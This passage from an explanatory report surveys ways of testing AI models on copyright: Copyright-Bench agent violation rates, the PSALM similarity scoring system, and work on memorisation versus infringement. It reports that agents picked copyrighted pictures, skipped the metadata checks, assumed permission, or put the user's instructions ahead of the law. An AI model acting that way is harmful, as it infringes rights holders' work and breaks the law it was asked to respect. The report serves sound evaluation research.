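| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so choosing at random would produce a violation rate of 50 percent. With the neutral wording, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and the other models in the table only slightly better. These rates apply only to this collection. An agent that ignored copyright would have a much higher violation rate on a website where nine out of ten pictures were protected.

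All 11 models had far fewer violations when the user asked them to respect copyright, though none did as well as the human participants. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures appear to come from groups of only about 15 people per task. When asked to respect copyright, about one person in 44 chose a copyrighted picture, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent, slightly above Claude 4.5 Opus's 11 percent.

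As the last column shows, telling the commercial models not to worry about rights made them choose fewer copyrighted pictures than the neutral wording did. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning copyright may have led the models to take it into account. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, chose more copyrighted pictures when given the same instruction. All 11 models date from December 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

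The researchers examined 100 violations by three of the models to see what had gone wrong. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it opened the metadata but lost track of which pictures were protected, or assumed that the user already had permission because the picture was in the project folder. In about 10, it put the user's instructions ahead of the law.

The assumption about permission is sometimes reasonable, because DepositPhotos sells licences and a company might well keep pictures it has paid for in a folder like this one. Hui and colleagues counted every such picture as a violation because the agent had no sign of a licence. A careful agent could have asked the user or chosen one of the 100 free pictures.

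The researchers could give each picture a yes-or-no label because they left out every case where fair use was plausible. They also left out licences with conditions, such as crediting the photographer. Copyright-Bench therefore tests whether an agent looks up a fact and acts on it, much as a website has to check for California's opt-out signal. Hui and colleagues recommend testing plausible fair use cases in future, but a notice in a file would not be enough to label those.

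### Scoring similarity under EU law

PSALM, a system from Maastricht University, comes closer to legal judgment. Scharrenberg and Sun built it (*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, 2026) because most copyright filters look only for copied wording, while a text can also infringe by taking a novel's characters and plot. Some of its thirteen metrics measure overlapping words, and the others use a language model to compare two texts.

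The language model checks for six kinds of similarity: writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the invented world. It also checks for four reasons a similarity might be lawful. Three are the exceptions for parody, pastiche and quotation, and the fourth is that the shared elements are standard for the genre, such as a detective who drinks too much.

Each comparison consists of smaller questions. One question about writing style covers vocabulary, for which the model compares the range, length and formality of the words and ignores what the texts mean. The model answers each question by choosing one of five levels of similarity, and the system weights and combines the answers.

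The weights can decide the result. Suppose a system scores the similarity of two stories at 0.8 for plot, 0.4 for characters and 0.3 for voice, and flags any pair that averages above 0.55. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 and the system doesn't flag the pair. If plot counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the average is 0.575 and it does. EU copyright law does not supply these weights or the threshold, so someone has to choose them. Burk raised the same objection to automated fair use.

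Scharrenberg and Sun tried PSALM on Llama 3.2 models that they had trained on translations of historical Dutch literature. Training made the models' writing more similar to the books on every measure, including those that go beyond copied words. An "unlearning" method, which trains a model away from chosen outputs, then greatly reduced the similarity but left traces of the books' style.

The models' writing also somewhat resembled the books before this training. So a high score does not by itself show that a model copied a book, since two stories can share the conventions of a genre or period. Imitating an author's style is also not necessarily infringement, because copyright protects particular expression rather than style.

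Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Until then, PSALM can show that one version of a model imitates a book more closely than another, but no score has an established legal meaning. PSALM may be more useful for sorting texts for a lawyer than for deciding whether to block them.

The legal instructions also need updating as the law changes. PSALM's test for pastiche uses criteria that Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the CJEU, proposed in 2025, but the court gave its own definition in April 2026. Someone could quickly update the instruction, as with a guard model that reads a written policy, but would then have to check that the language model followed the new definition.

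### Memorised text and infringement

Many technical studies avoid these judgments by measuring memorisation, meaning how much of its training text a model can reproduce. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Under US law, infringement requires a protected work, copying of its protected parts, and no exception such as fair use. Measuring matching words addresses only part of this test.

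| Output | Matching words | Likely result in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* | All | Lawful, because the copyright has expired |
| A verse of a recent song, for a critic to analyse | All | Probably fair use |
| A protected novel's plot and characters, retold in new words | Few | May infringe |
| The facts from a news article, in new words | Few | Lawful, because nobody owns facts |

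The last two rows differ because copyright protects some works more broadly than others. Haviv and colleagues explain that a novel full of original characters has "thick" protection, which can cover a retelling, while a factual news article has "thin" protection, which covers little more than its exact wording. The same amount of overlap can therefore infringe one work but not another, and a filter with a single threshold can't account for this.

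Memorisation tests also measure what a determined person can extract, not what ordinary users receive. Haviv and colleagues describe researchers who obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book. Someone who can do that already has at least part of the text. The US copyright in the novel expired at the start of 2021, so even a perfect copy would not infringe there.

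Not all courts share this view of memorisation. Scharrenberg and Sun report that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are themselves a reproduction. It also held the company, not the user, responsible for what the model reproduces. Under that reasoning, a memorisation test could be strong evidence that the model contains an unlawful copy, but it would not show whether a particular critic may quote a particular verse.

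### Contested uses

None of the tests described here measures how well a model decides contested fair use requests. *Silicon Formalism* covers a choice between two states' laws, and Copyright-Bench excludes plausible fair use. PSALM covers some exceptions under EU law, but its scores still need legal validation. The privacy tests based on court cases are closer to real disputes but do not show whether a model can weigh legitimate interests when key facts are missing.

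Answers are hard to mark when good lawyers disagree about them. One possible method comes from a study of AI tutors for contract law. Salinas (2026) had experts compare language models' answers with law professors' instead of checking them against a single correct answer. The experts preferred the models' answers and flagged 3.5 percent of them as harmful, compared with 12 percent of the professors'. Explaining contract law to a student is a different task from deciding a dispute, but experts could compare two reasoned decisions on a fair use request in much the same way.

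Researchers could also record lawyers' disagreement in the labels. Suppose ten copyright lawyers review a critic's request, and six consider it lawful. Under a majority vote, the label would be "lawful", and a model that gave "lawful" a probability of 99 percent would be scored as completely right. A better score would compare the model's probability with the 60 percent of lawyers who chose "lawful", so that a model would score higher for rating the request as a close case.

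Each request should also come in several versions, some with facts missing. In one, the user would say she is writing a review, and in another that she wants to print the verse on mugs. In a third, she would give no purpose, and the best response would often be to ask what it is. A test that allows only "grant" and "refuse" would mark that response wrong.
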